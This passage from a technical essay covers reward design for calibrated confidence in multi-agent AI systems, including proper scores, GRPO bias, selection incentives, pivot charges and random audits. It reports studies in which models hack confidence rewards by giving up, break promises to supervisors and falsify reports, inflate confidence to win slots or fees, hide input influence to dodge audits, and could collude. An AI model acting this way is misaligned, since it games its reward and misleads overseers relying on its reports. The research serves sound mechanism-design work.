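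Training the confidence separately avoids the conflict between accuracy and calibration. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, let a model answer, check the answer, and then adjust the probabilities that the model gives to each possible confidence from 0 to 100. If it states $i$ percent with probability $\pi_i$, the loss is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{100}\pi_i\left(y-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2.$$

This loss is the average squared error the model would get if it drew its confidence at random from those probabilities. It is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the percentage nearest to $p$. The answer's correctness is a fixed label, so the model can't reduce the loss by choosing a worse answer. Each example trains every confidence level at once, whereas reinforcement learning scores only the number the model stated.

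The results depended heavily on the model. On HotpotQA, the calibration error fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama and from 0.68 to 0.10 for Ministral, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5-7B. All three were trained with the same proper loss, so its properness can't explain the difference.

### When a wrong answer earns more than an honest attempt

The reward of Damani and colleagues gives equal weight to correctness and squared error. A designer who wants better calibration might increase the weight on the squared error from 1 to $k$. An honest report then earns, on average,

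$$p-k\,p(1-p).$$

The model can also score zero by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and reporting a confidence of zero, because it then gets no correctness reward and no penalty. Suppose a bug is hard and A's best patch has a 0.3 chance of passing. With $k=1$, an honest attempt scores $0.3-0.21=0.09$, which is better than giving up. With $k=2$, it scores $0.3-0.42=-0.12$, so A does better by submitting an empty patch. In general, giving up scores higher when $p<1-1/k$. This threshold is zero for $k=1$ and one half for $k=2$.

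A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent an agent from submitting an empty patch and reporting a zero probability that it works. The report is honest and perfectly calibrated, but the reward has made the patch worse.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and work out which rewards prevent it. Suppose the reward is proper, and an answer given with confidence $r$ earns $f(r)$ if correct and $g(r)$ if wrong. An honest model's expected reward then changes with its probability of being correct, $p$, at the rate $f(p)-g(p)$. Trying harder therefore never lowers the expected reward if a correct answer always earns at least as much as a wrong one at the same confidence. Under a proper reward, $f$ never falls and $g$ never rises as confidence increases, so a designer only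 has to compare them at zero confidence. With $k=1$, both are zero there, so the reward passes. With $k=2$, a correct answer earns $-1$ there and a wrong one earns 0, so the reward fails.

Tan and colleagues also interpret the safe rewards using a quiz that Kalai and colleagues proposed. The quiz has a stated threshold $t$. Abstaining earns nothing, a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above $t$. Tan and colleagues prove that every safe reward is a weighted mixture of such quizzes, apart from constant terms that don't favor wrong answers. The reward with $k=1$ comes from drawing $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and treating any report $r$ below $t$ as an abstention. Otherwise, a correct answer earns $2(1-t)$ points and a wrong one loses $2t$. Averaging over $t$ gives $1-(1-r)^2$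 for a correct answer and $-r^2$ for a wrong one. A deliberately wrong answer doesn't beat abstaining in any of these quizzes, so it can't beat an honest attempt in the mixture.

Tan and colleagues then trained three small models: Qwen 2.5 (3B) Instruct, Qwen 3 (4B) and Gemma 4 (E2B) Instruct. The four datasets were HotpotQA, a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random from each question, and two sets of mathematics problems, BigMath and DeepMath-103K. They trained only Qwen 2.5 on all four. The table gives Qwen 2.5's accuracy in percent under six rewards, along with the chance of success below which giving up earns more than an honest attempt.

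| Reward | Giving up pays below | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | never | 62.7 | 21.0 | 32.3 | 53.1 |
| Correctness minus squared error ($k=1$) | never | 63.2 | 20.3 | 31.2 | 51.1 |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error ($k=2$) | 0.50 | 53.0 | 9.6 | 31.9 | 0.0 |
| Correctness plus log score (Log-1) | 0.65 | 20.2 | 2.0 | 27.5 | 0.0 |
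| Correctness plus 0.19 × log score | 0.013 | 62.7 | 20.9 | 31.4 | 53.3 |
| Squared error only | always | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On HotpotQA-Modified, the results follow the theory closely. The unsafe rewards caused the largest relative drop in accuracy on the hard questions, and Log-1, which has the higher threshold, lowered accuracy more than $k=2$ did. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Training on the squared error alone made accuracy collapse on every dataset, because a wrong answer with zero confidence gets a perfect score.

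The threshold doesn't predict how far the damage spreads, though. On the hard BigMath questions, average accuracy was well below one half, yet doubling the weight lowered it by less than half a point. Perhaps the model could solve some of these problems almost every time and the others almost never, in which case giving up on the others would barely reduce accuracy. On DeepMath, the same reward wiped out accuracy even on easy problems, more than half of which the model had been getting right. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when the hacking occurs.

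No positive weight makes the logarithmic score safe at every confidence, because the penalty grows without limit as the stated confidence in a correct answer approaches zero. Damani and colleagues excluded the score from their theorem for a similar reason. With a weight of $1/\ln 202$, or about 0.19, it is safe for confidences above 1/203, and limiting reports to the range from 1/203 to 202/203 removes the remaining unsafe cases. Even without this limit, the score did no visible harm in the experiment.

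Within the safe class, a designer can still choose whether to penalize overconfidence or underconfidence more. One reward that Tan and colleagues tested gives $r$ for a correct answer and $r+\ln(1-r)$ for a wrong one, which penalizes overstating confidence more than understating it by the same amount. Models trained with rewards of this type were generally less overconfident than those trained with rewards biased the other way. But on the easy DeepMath problems, this reward brought Qwen 2.5's accuracy down to 33.1 percent, so a safe incentive doesn't guarantee that training will preserve accuracy.

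The same test covers agents that propose several patches. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to list several answers with a confidence for each. The reward was the number of correct answers minus the average squared error. With three answers, the error on each has a weight of one third, well within the limit. A coordinator could use the extra confidences, since an agent's second choice may be the patch that another agent submitted. On a medical diagnosis task, the model averaged 0.77 correct diagnoses per case, compared with 0.65 from three separate samples of a model trained to give one answer. However, its top answer was correct only 43 percent of the time, instead of 55 percent.

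### How the optimizer can undo a proper score

The training algorithm may change even a proper reward before using it to update the model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, samples a group of attempts at each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that the division makes models overconfident about uncertain events.

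Suppose A judges existing patches of a kind that pass 70 percent of the time, and its sampled reports cluster around 0.7. Every report in a group is scored against the same test result. Under the logarithmic score, raising a report by 0.01 gains about 0.014 if the patch passes and loses about 0.033 if it fails. Weighted by their probabilities, the gain and the loss are both about 0.01, so on average training does not push the reports up or down.

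Dividing by the spread of rewards in the group upsets this balance. The spread is also larger when the patch fails, in the same proportion of 0.033 to 0.014, so the division makes the upward and downward pushes equal in size. The upward push comes 70 percent of the time and the downward push 30 percent, so the reports rise toward 1. In effect, the algorithm replaces the logarithmic score with the linear score from the previous section, under which any agent with a belief above one half should claim certainty. The quadratic score gives the same result. Bereket and Leskovec found a similar bias when they computed the updates for the quadratic score, but they trained models only with the logarithmic one.

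Their first experiment used a toy model that predicted yes-or-no outcomes in 20 categories, each with its own true rate. GRPO pushed the forecasts to the lowest allowed value, 0.01, in categories where the true rate was below one half, and to the highest, 0.99, where it was above. They then trained Qwen3-4B on results from laboratory experiments to predict whether suppressing one gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in cells. The calibration error was 0.29 with GRPO and 0.04 when they removed only the division by the standard deviation.

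Two other algorithms did as well without modification. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) compares each reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward, and REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) compares it with the average reward of the other attempts. Neither divides the difference by the spread of the rewards. Bereket and Leskovec also tested clipping, a common way to limit the size of each update, and found that it did not bias the forecasts.

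The problem showed up in the average score on held-out questions, which began to fall early in training under GRPO. Accuracy alone would not have revealed it, because all four methods were right 67 or 68 percent of the time when a forecast above one half counted as a "yes".

The argument depends on every attempt in a group facing the same outcome. They do when agents judge an existing patch, but when each attempt produces its own patch, some pass and others fail, so the bias may take a different form. Leaving out the division is an easy precaution in either case, and Tan and colleagues left it out in their experiments.

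### Whether training improves a confidence-weighted vote

A coordinator cares about calibration mainly because it should improve the combined answer. Damani and colleagues tested this by sampling many answers from their trained model and weighting each vote by its stated confidence. Averaged over seven datasets, the weighted vote was more accurate than either a plain majority vote or the single most confident answer.

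A later comparison was less favorable to their reward. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in several ways and averaged the voting results over a set of benchmarks. Their own method, RLCM, trains a probe, a small network that estimates confidence from the model's internal activations. At several points in the reasoning, they stop the model and make it answer to estimate whether it is on course to succeed. They reward both correct answers and much higher probe confidence at promising points than at unpromising ones.

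| Training | Source of confidence | Single answer | Majority vote | Confidence-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCM | probe | 62.7 | 73.3 | 74.8 |
| Correctness only (GRPO) | probe | 62.9 | 71.9 | 72.3 |
| Correctness minus squared error | stated number | 58.9 | 68.3 | 67.5 |

Plain voting raised accuracy by 9 to 11 points over a single answer for all three models. Weighting the votes by confidence added another 1.5 points for RLCM and 0.4 for the correctness-trained model, but lowered accuracy by 0.8 points for the model trained on the squared error.

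These rows don't isolate the effect of the reward, because only the last model stated its confidence. Its numbers fell in a narrow range, so they did little to distinguish one vote from another, while a probe can give any value. Wang and colleagues removed this difference in another test by applying the squared-error penalty to the probe's final reading. Their own method still had much lower calibration errors, for example 0.06 instead of 0.22 on a set of 2024 competition problems. But they didn't report voting results for that version, so the effect of the reward on voting remains unclear.

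All the votes in these experiments also come from copies of one model. If agents A, B and C run on different models, the coordinator has to compare confidences across them, and one model could be well calibrated while another overstates all its confidences. A probe reading also isn't a report in the sense used here, because the agent doesn't choose it the way it chooses a number to write. The coordinator can obtain one only if it has access to the model's internals.

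### Behavior that scored well and pursuit of the score

Training may not produce the score-maximizing agent that the guarantees assume. It reinforces whatever behavior earned a high reward, and a model can learn that behavior without representing the reward. Suppose two models have learned to report 0.6 for a certain kind of patch. One may do so out of habit when the evidence looks a certain way, while the other may work out which report the grader rewards and give that. As long as the grader rewards honest reports, both models give the same output. If a coordinator then starts selecting the agents with the highest reports, the first model may keep reporting 0.6, but the second has a reason to inflate its report.

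Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, devised a way to tell such models apart. They train two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, that describe what its grader rewards and what its developer wants. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and the developer's leadership wants honesty. The other set reverses the two. The more the copies differ, each toward what its documents say the grader rewards, the more the model is seeking reward.

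They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, but then couldn't complete its coding task without it. The late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards task completion, and 9 percent of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The gap also widened during training in a second test, which gave the model an incentive to falsify a report.

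Højmark and colleagues also instilled beliefs about harmless coding style choices, such as whether the grader prefers single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the later versions followed the grader more when its preferences conflicted with the law or with what users or the developer wanted. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend was clear on two of the four main task sets and mixed on the other two. Training a model to cheat on tests also strengthened its tendency to follow the grader. Such training raised the average shift toward the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

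None of these tests asked for probabilities, and they cover versions of o3 without safety training. Still, they make it risky to assume that a model that reports honestly during training will keep doing so. A model that follows its grader is closer to the agent in the theorems, so a proper score should elicit honest reports from it as long as it believes the score determines its reward. If it comes to believe that the coordinator's choice of agents matters instead, its earlier training on a proper score may not keep its reports honest.

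## Removing the reward for inflated confidence

A proper score no longer guarantees honesty once a coordinator also uses the reports to choose among agents. In the earlier contest, two review slots go to the agents with the highest reports. Suppose A, B and C believe their patches have chances of 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60 of passing. A slot may bring an agent points in training, extra computing time or more tasks later, or bring its operator a fee. Let $b$ be the benefit's value, in the same units as the score.

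### How much inflation a benefit can buy

If C reports 0.60, it gets no slot. Zhou and colleagues compare what such an agent gains by crossing the cutoff with what it loses in score. Overstating a belief by $d$ costs $\eta d^2$ under a quadratic score with weight $\eta$, so inflation pays whenever

$$b>\eta d^2.$$

With $b=0.05$ and $\eta=1$, an agent gains more than it loses by crossing any gap below $\sqrt{0.05}$, or about 0.22. C only has to report 0.66, which loses it 0.0036 and gains it 0.05.

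Giving the score more weight narrows the range of profitable lies but never eliminates it. Deterring C takes a weight of about 14, and deterring an agent that needs to add only 0.01 takes a weight of 500. The agent gets the full benefit once the cutoff is reached, while its loss in score grows with the square of the lie. The logarithmic and spherical scores don't solve this, because their losses also grow with the square for small lies.

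A coordinator can remove the jump by choosing patches at random, with a chance of selection that rises gradually with the report. Suppose the chance rises by $k$ per unit of reported probability. C then maximizes $bkr-\eta(r-q)^2$, and its best report is

$$r=q+\frac{bk}{2\eta}.$$

If the chance climbs from zero to one over a quarter of the scale, $k$ is 4. With the same $b$ and $\eta$, every agent in that range then overstates its belief by 0.1. This is easier to correct than the effect of a jump, because if all agents have the same benefit and face the same slope, their ranking doesn't change and the coordinator can subtract 0.1 from each report. But benefits usually differ, and most smooth selection rules are steeper in some places than in others.

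*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) suggests that random selection could make honest reporting achievable if the score is curved enough. Under the formula above, however, adding curvature to a smooth score such as the quadratic one shrinks the overstatement without removing it. Random selection also means the coordinator must sometimes accept the worse patch.

### When the team shares one reward

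Another idea is to remove private benefits and reward every agent for the accuracy of the combined forecast. This aligns the agents with the team, but it doesn't make their reports honest.

Suppose agents A and B judge whether the same patch works. Half of all patches work. Each agent runs its own check, which gives the right result 70 percent of the time, and the two checks err independently. An agent whose check is positive therefore believes the patch has a 0.7 probability of working. The coordinator averages the two reports and rewards both agents with the quadratic score of that average.

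Let $x$ be the report that each agent gives after a positive check, and $1-x$ the report after a negative one. If A's check is positive, B's is positive too with probability $0.7^2+0.3^2=0.58$, so A expects B's report to be $0.58x+0.42(1-x)=0.42+0.16x$. A does best when the average it expects equals its own belief of 0.7. Its best report is therefore

$$2\times0.7-(0.42+0.16x)=0.98-0.16x.$$

In equilibrium this equals $x$, which gives $x=0.98/1.16\approx0.845$. Each agent believes 0.7 and reports 0.845.

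The inflated reports make the combined forecast more accurate. When both checks are positive, the patch works with probability $0.49/0.58 \approx 0.845$, which is exactly the average of the inflated reports. Honest reports would average only 0.7. The expected squared error of the average is 0.181 in equilibrium and 0.193 with honest reports.

Inflated reports cause problems when someone uses them for another purpose. If two agents who each believe 0.7 both report 0.845, a second coordinator that multiplies the odds of their reports gets 0.967. It is better to fix the aggregation rule. Multiplying the odds of two honest reports of 0.7 gives 0.845, and honesty is an equilibrium under that rule because no other pair of reports can improve the forecast.

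Correlated evidence weakens the motive to inflate. If B's check is positive with probability $c$ whenever A's is, the equilibrium report is $(0.4+c)/(2c)$. This report falls from 0.845 when the checks are independent to 0.7 when the two agents always see the same result, but it never falls below the agent's belief.

*When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (Wang, 2026) concludes instead that agents with positively correlated beliefs under-report rare events. In a simulation with five agents, the share of missed events rises from 0.028 to 0.203. However, each agent earns its own quadratic score rather than a shared reward, and the paper assumes that the true probability equals the average of the agents' beliefs. An agent's best report is then its expectation of the outcome given what it knows. This is an honest report in the usual sense, since the paper's "beliefs"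 are raw signals that still need correcting.

That correction typically pulls high signals down and low signals up, and it leaves the average unchanged. The uniform downward shift in the paper seems to come from an algebra error. The proof uses the average of $b(1-y)-(1-b)y$, where $b$ is now the agent's belief. This simplifies to $b-y$, which averages zero because the paper also sets the event's frequency equal to the mean belief. The simulation doesn't support the formula either, since the formula predicts a shift of about 0.03 for these settings and the simulated bias is 0.375.

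Wang proposes paying each agent its marginal contribution to the team's decision. The proof that this makes honesty a dominant strategy assumes that averaging honest reports leads to the best decision, which is false in the two-check example. Suppose the team merges a patch only when the average exceeds 0.8. After two positive checks, honest reports average 0.7, so the team rejects a patch that has a 0.845 chance of working. If A reports 0.95 instead of 0.7 after a positive check, the average is 0.825 when B's check is positive and 0.625 when it is negative. The team then decides correctly in both cases, so inflating its report raises A's marginal contribution.

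### What models do when confidence wins a slot

These calculations describe agents that maximize their payoff. Zhou and colleagues tested whether language models inflate their confidence without help in working out the payoffs. They used AgentWebBench, in which agents retrieve web content to answer a query. Six agents competed for two slots on each of 200 queries. Two agents ran on Qwen3-8B, two on Qwen3-4B and two on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

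The experimenters held each agent's candidate, evidence and initial confidence fixed. They then asked the same model for a final confidence under three descriptions of the payoff, collecting 1,200 reports for each. With the neutral description, they only asked again, to measure how much reports change when the question is merely repeated. The last column covers the agents whose initial confidence was below the cutoff.

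| Payoff described to the model | Average change relative to neutral | Average distance from initial confidence | Eligible agents that crossed the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (neutral) | 0 | 0.185 | 0% |
| Selection benefit only | +0.218 | 0.387 | 95.8% |
| Selection benefit plus Brier score | +0.070 | 0.225 | 51.6% |

The 95 percent confidence intervals for the two increases run from 0.196 to 0.249 and from 0.053 to 0.088, so chance is unlikely to explain either one. In the neutral row, asking a second time moved reports by 0.185 on average, so a designer who compares reports before and after a rule change without a control group could mistake ordinary variation for strategic reporting.

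Adding the Brier score helped more than the theory predicts. A slot was worth 1 in these experiments and the score had weight 1, so $b>\eta d^2$ held for any lie smaller than 1, and every excluded agent would have gained by crossing. About half did not cross. They may have valued accuracy for its own sake, or they may not have worked out which report would maximize their reward. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. If the second is correct, the benefit may disappear with more capable models, because they would do the calculation.

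Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, found inflated confidence in a different setting. A user decides whether to delegate each task to an agent, and the agent earns a fee for every delegated task, even if it fails. The experimenters told a language model its true chance of success on each task, so it didn't have to estimate it. The model claimed high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks it would probably fail. It almost never understated its confidence on the tasks it would probably complete, claiming high confidence on 98 percent of them.

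They also gave the model real multiple-choice mathematics questions, on which it had to judge its own chances of being right. It overstated its accuracy by 0.096 on average when asked directly and by 0.192 when the fee was at stake. The fee also made the reports less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers fell from 0.285 to 0.139, and answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.90 were right 74.0 percent of the time instead of 86.8 percent.

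### Paying back the selection benefit

If the team created the benefit of being selected, for example by awarding training points for it, the team can stop providing it. Often the team can't remove the benefit, because reviewed patches bring an operator more business. It can then offset the benefit by charging each selected agent what the benefit is worth to that agent.

Boutilier worked this out for experts who care about the decision their forecast will influence. The example is a mayor who asks a weather forecaster about rain before choosing between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony. The forecaster is related to the owner of the hall and would like to predict rain. The mayor pays a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the decision:

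$$\text{payment}=S(r,y)-b(\text{decision}).$$

The payment and the private benefit add up to exactly $S(r,y)$, so an honest report is best for the forecaster. Boutilier also proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal in this setting equals some proper score minus the private benefit. A designer who ignores the benefit therefore can't guarantee honesty by choosing a different score.

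The forecaster doesn't need to know how the mayor decides. The mayor can announce the score and promise to deduct the benefit of whichever decision follows. A coordinator can likewise keep its selection rule private, as long as the agents trust it to make the right deduction.

In the example with three patches, C's expected score is 0.76 if it reports 0.60 and 0.7564 if it reports 0.66. If the coordinator takes back the 0.05 that a slot is worth, C loses 0.0036 by inflating its report instead of gaining 0.0464.

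This is harder when agents can decline to report. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, a selected agent with a belief of 0.60 would expect 0.76 from the score and give back 1, so it would pay 0.24 on balance. It would still come out ahead because it keeps the benefit. But if it thinks the coordinator might give it a slot anyway, it would rather say nothing and keep the whole benefit. To avoid this, Boutilier requires that an honest report always leave the agent at least as well off as its favorite decision would. Adding a fixed 0.25 to every agent's payment is enough here. This doesn't affect what an agent should report, but the team has to fund it.

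The bigger difficulty is that the coordinator must know $b$. Boutilier shows that if the coordinator knows each benefit to within a range of width $\delta$ and uses a fixed estimate throughout, such as the midpoint, no agent can gain more than $\delta$ by lying. For the quadratic score, this limits the lie to $\sqrt{\delta/\eta}$. This is the threshold formula with the uncompensated part of the benefit in place of $b$. Because of the square root, even a small uncompensated benefit can reward a much larger lie. If a slot is worth 0.06 and the team takes back 0.05, an agent still gains by crossing any gap below 0.1.

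Such lies do limited harm because they only swap patches that the coordinator rates almost equally. Boutilier therefore suggests concentrating the score's curvature around the points where the decision changes. This works better for a fixed rule such as "merge above 0.99" than for a contest for slots, where the cutoff moves with the other agents' reports.

### Charging for the patch that loses its slot

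Once the team has returned the benefit, C no longer gains by inflating its confidence, but it loses only 0.0036 if it does. A model that reasons roughly about its payoff could easily overlook a loss that small. Zhou and colleagues increase the loss by making each agent bear the effect that its selection has on everyone else.

They add two terms, a credit and a charge. An agent with a slot earns a credit equal to the slot's value if an audit shows that its candidate works. It is also charged the value that the other agents lose because of its presence, according to their reports. Economists call this a pivot charge, after work by Clarke in 1971. To calculate it, the coordinator reallocates the slots without the agent, adds up the reported value that the others would then have, and subtracts the reported value they have now.

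Suppose each slot is worth 1. Without C, the coordinator would pick A and B, whose reports add up to 1.35. If C reports 0.60, A and B keep their slots and C pays nothing. If C reports 0.66, it displaces B, the others' total falls from 1.35 to 0.70, and C pays the difference of 0.65. C believes its patch has a 0.60 chance of passing, so it expects a credit of 0.60. It therefore expects to lose 0.05, in addition to the loss in score.

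| What C earns ($b=0.05$, $\eta=1$) | Expected payoff from reporting 0.60 | Expected payoff from reporting 0.66 | Gain from inflating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score and selection benefit | 0.7600 | 0.8064 | +0.0464 |
| Score, with the benefit paid back | 0.7600 | 0.7564 | −0.0036 |
| Credit and charge added | 0.7600 | 0.7064 | −0.0536 |

The agents that deserve their slots expect a net gain. A and B each pay 0.60, the probability reported for the patch that would replace theirs. A expects a credit of 0.70 and B expects 0.65, so their expected net gains are 0.10 and 0.05.

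The general proof follows the same reasoning. Apart from the score, agent $i$ expects

$$x_i(a)\,q_i+\sum_{j\ne i}x_j(a)\,r_j-H_i,$$

where $x_i(a)$ is again the value of agent $i$'s slot, and $H_i$ is what the others would have without agent $i$. Agent $i$ can't affect $H_i$. The coordinator chooses the allocation that maximizes the first two terms with $r_i$ in place of $q_i$. By reporting $r_i=q_i$, the agent therefore gets the coordinator to maximize the agent's own payoff. This is true whatever the other agents report, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

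The score is still necessary. Without it, C would earn the same from any report below 0.65, since no such report wins a slot. When Zhou and colleagues left out the score in test cases they constructed, the range of equally good reports was 0.459 wide on average.

The charge also makes a mistaken estimate of $b$ less damaging. Near the cutoff, the loss from displacing a better patch is proportional to the gap, whereas the loss in score is proportional to the square of the gap. If 0.01 of the benefit remains uncompensated, an agent gains by inflating its report to cross gaps of up to 0.1 under the simpler remedy. With the credit and charge, it still gains, but only for gaps of up to about 0.01.

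### Testing only some of the patches

Both remedies use outcomes, and running the full test suite on every patch may cost too much. An audit tests a randomly chosen part of the patches. Agent $i$'s patch gets a test with probability $\epsilon_i$, and the coordinator divides every payment that depends on the result by $\epsilon_i$. If it tests three patches in ten, each tested patch counts for ten thirds. This is inverse-probability weighting, and it leaves every expected payment unchanged. The full payment is

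$$T_i=-b_i(a)-p_i+\frac{z_i}{\epsilon_i}\Big[x_i(a)\,y_i+\eta\,S(r_i,y_i)\Big],$$

where $p_i$ is the pivot charge and $z_i$ is 1 if the coordinator tests the patch and 0 otherwise. The simpler remedy leaves out $p_i$ and the credit $x_i(a)\,y_i$. In both cases the coordinator has to audit patches without slots too, or else C's report would never face a score.

Zhou and colleagues fix the audit probability before the agents report. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why, by studying audits that depend on the report. In that study, a model answers a question and reports how strongly each part of the input influenced its answer. An auditor alters some of the parts to see whether the answer changes, and deducts the squared error of each report it checks.

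When most audits go to the parts that the model calls important, the model can avoid audits by calling a part unimportant. It has a reason to do this because even an honest report rarely matches a noisy measurement exactly, so every audit brings some penalty. Under this scheme, a program that maximized its payoff reported zero influence for 36.9 percent of the parts. When the audits didn't depend on the reports, it was always truthful. Reserving a tenth of the audits for parts chosen regardless of the report brought truthful reporting to about 98 percent.

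Zhang and colleagues also ran the test on five language models. When the prompt listed the expected payoff of each option, the models switched almost completely between hiding influence and reporting it truthfully as the audit rule changed. They adapted much less when the prompt only described the rule.

Something similar can happen with patches if the team tests each one with a probability equal to its report and deducts the squared error when it runs a test, without reweighting. C's best report is then zero, because its patch will never be tested. If the team instead awards 1 minus the squared error for each tested patch, C gains from being tested, and its best report is about 0.94. Dividing the deduction or award by the actual probability of a test removes the incentives to avoid or seek one on average, as long as every report leaves some chance of a test.

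The audits must also be unpredictable. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.3 and C finds out that the team will test its patch. A credit of 1 becomes 3.33, so C expects 2.00 in credit from a slot for which it pays 0.65, and it should inflate its report. If B finds out that the team won't test its patch, it would pay 0.60 for a slot and get no credit, so it should report a low number and lose the slot. A model that can recognize which tasks come with a test suite has much the same incentives.

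Sparse audits make payments erratic even when the averages are right. If $F$ is the part of the payment that depends on the outcome, the variance after reweighting is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[F^2]}{\epsilon}-\big(\mathbb{E}[F]\big)^2.$$

Zhou and colleagues found in experiments that auditing one candidate in ten, instead of every candidate, made the variance 15 times as high on the web task and 30 times as high on a database task. In more than half of the rounds, the coordinator audited none of the six agents. The theorem no longer covers an agent that dislikes risk, and a model in training gets a much noisier signal.

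The team can avoid part of this variance by paying the constant 1 in the score $1-(y-r)^2$ every time and reweighting only the squared error. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and C's honest report of 0.60, this reduces the variance from 5.29 to 0.61. Each report has the same expected payment as before, so the incentives don't change.

### What models did and what an optimizer did

Zhou and colleagues evaluated the two remedies in two ways that measure different things. In the first, language models chose the reports for the same 200 queries as before, using the payoff tool mentioned earlier. The tool listed the options without pointing out the best one.

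| Results with the payoff tool | Score only, benefit not paid back | Benefit paid back | Credit and charge added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance between report and belief | 0.325 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| Eligible agents that crossed the cutoff | 75.3% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Queries with the same selection as under honest reports | 0% | 92.5% | 85.5% |
| Mean squared error of the reports | 0.729 | 0.412 | 0.403 |

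Both remedies removed nearly all the inflation. The simpler one kept reports closer to beliefs and reproduced the honest selection 7 percentage points more often (95 percent interval 1.5 to 12.5). The version with the charge had fewer cutoff crossings and a slightly lower squared error. The lower error doesn't indicate greater honesty, because the beliefs themselves had an error of 0.414, and reports slightly further from them happened to be closer to the outcomes.

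The first column shows the risk of giving agents a calculator while leaving the benefit in place. Under the same payoff, 75.3 percent of eligible agents crossed the cutoff with the tool, compared with 51.6 percent in the earlier experiment without it. Better reasoning about payoffs makes a flawed rule work worse, although it helps when the rule is sound.

In the second kind of test, a program replaced the models and submitted whichever permitted report had the highest expected payoff. With the score alone, its reports on the web task differed from the beliefs by an average of 0.354, and the coordinator never made the selection that honest reports would have produced. With the credit and charge, the average difference was 0.001, and the coordinator made that selection 99.2 percent of the time. On the database task, six specialist agents diagnosed 50 faults and the coordinator escalated two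 diagnoses. Adding the compensation, credit and charge raised the success rate from 62.7 to 90.7 percent.

These figures confirm that the formulas have the property stated in the theorem. They aren't evidence about language models, since the program was built to maximize and was allowed to report its exact belief. They also give no reason to prefer the more complicated remedy, because both remedies produced perfectly honest reports when the program maximized exactly.

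The charge makes the selection less sensitive to errors in the calculation. When Zhou and colleagues added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the program's payoff estimates, the selection changed in 18.6 percent of cases under the simpler remedy and in 11.2 percent with the credit and charge. Giving the score more weight can achieve the same robustness, but it took a weight of about 8, which multiplies the score's contribution to the variance by 64. When the coordinator misjudged the benefit by 5 percent, the selection matched the honest one about 15 percent of the time under the simpler remedy and 46.5 percent with the charge.

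The models reproduced the honest selection more often under the simpler remedy, even though the simulation with random errors favored the other one, so their mistakes probably don't resemble random noise. They may follow the simpler payoff more easily. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for rules that match two groups according to stated preferences. Language-model agents tended to report truthfully under a standard rule that rewards truthfulness, while more complex procedures sometimes gave less efficient results than the theory predicts. A team should probably start by paying back the selection benefit if it knows that benefit accurately, and add the charge if its estimate is rough.

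Honest reports were still poor forecasts on the web task. The models' actual beliefs had a squared error of 0.414, while always reporting 0.5 would have given 0.25. Better calibration didn't necessarily improve the selection. When the agents first discussed their confidence, the error fell to 0.198, but the quality of the retrieved documents, on a scale from 0 to 1, also fell, from 0.453 to 0.364. The coordinator needs beliefs that rank the candidates correctly, but a payment rule can only reveal the beliefs the agents already have.

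### Agents that look ahead or change their answers

The guarantees for both remedies cover a single round. If the coordinator keeps a record of each agent, a report also affects the slots that agent gets in later rounds, and the coordinator would have to estimate that benefit and deduct it too. Benefits from outside the system, such as publicity for the agent's operator, are even harder to estimate.

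In the model of Arghal and colleagues, concern for its reputation is not enough to keep an agent honest without payments. They prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in either round of a two-round game. If the user believed that the agent was honest, the user would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck, so the agent could exaggerate its confidence without hurting its reputation. Reputation restrains the agent only when a single failure could lose it the user's trust. The language model they tested was somewhat more cautious than the theory predicts. It inflated its confidence about 72 percent of the time in cases where the theory predicts it always would, apparently because it underestimated both how willing the user was to delegate and how secure its own reputation was.

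In that game, the user sees the outcome only after delegating, so an agent that expects to fail can hide its weakness by getting itself rejected. Auditing unselected patches prevents this.

The pivot charge is vulnerable to collusion because it depends on the other agents' reports. A and B each pay an amount equal to C's report, so all three could profit if C agreed to report zero in exchange for a share of the savings. The theorem rules out gains only for an agent acting alone.

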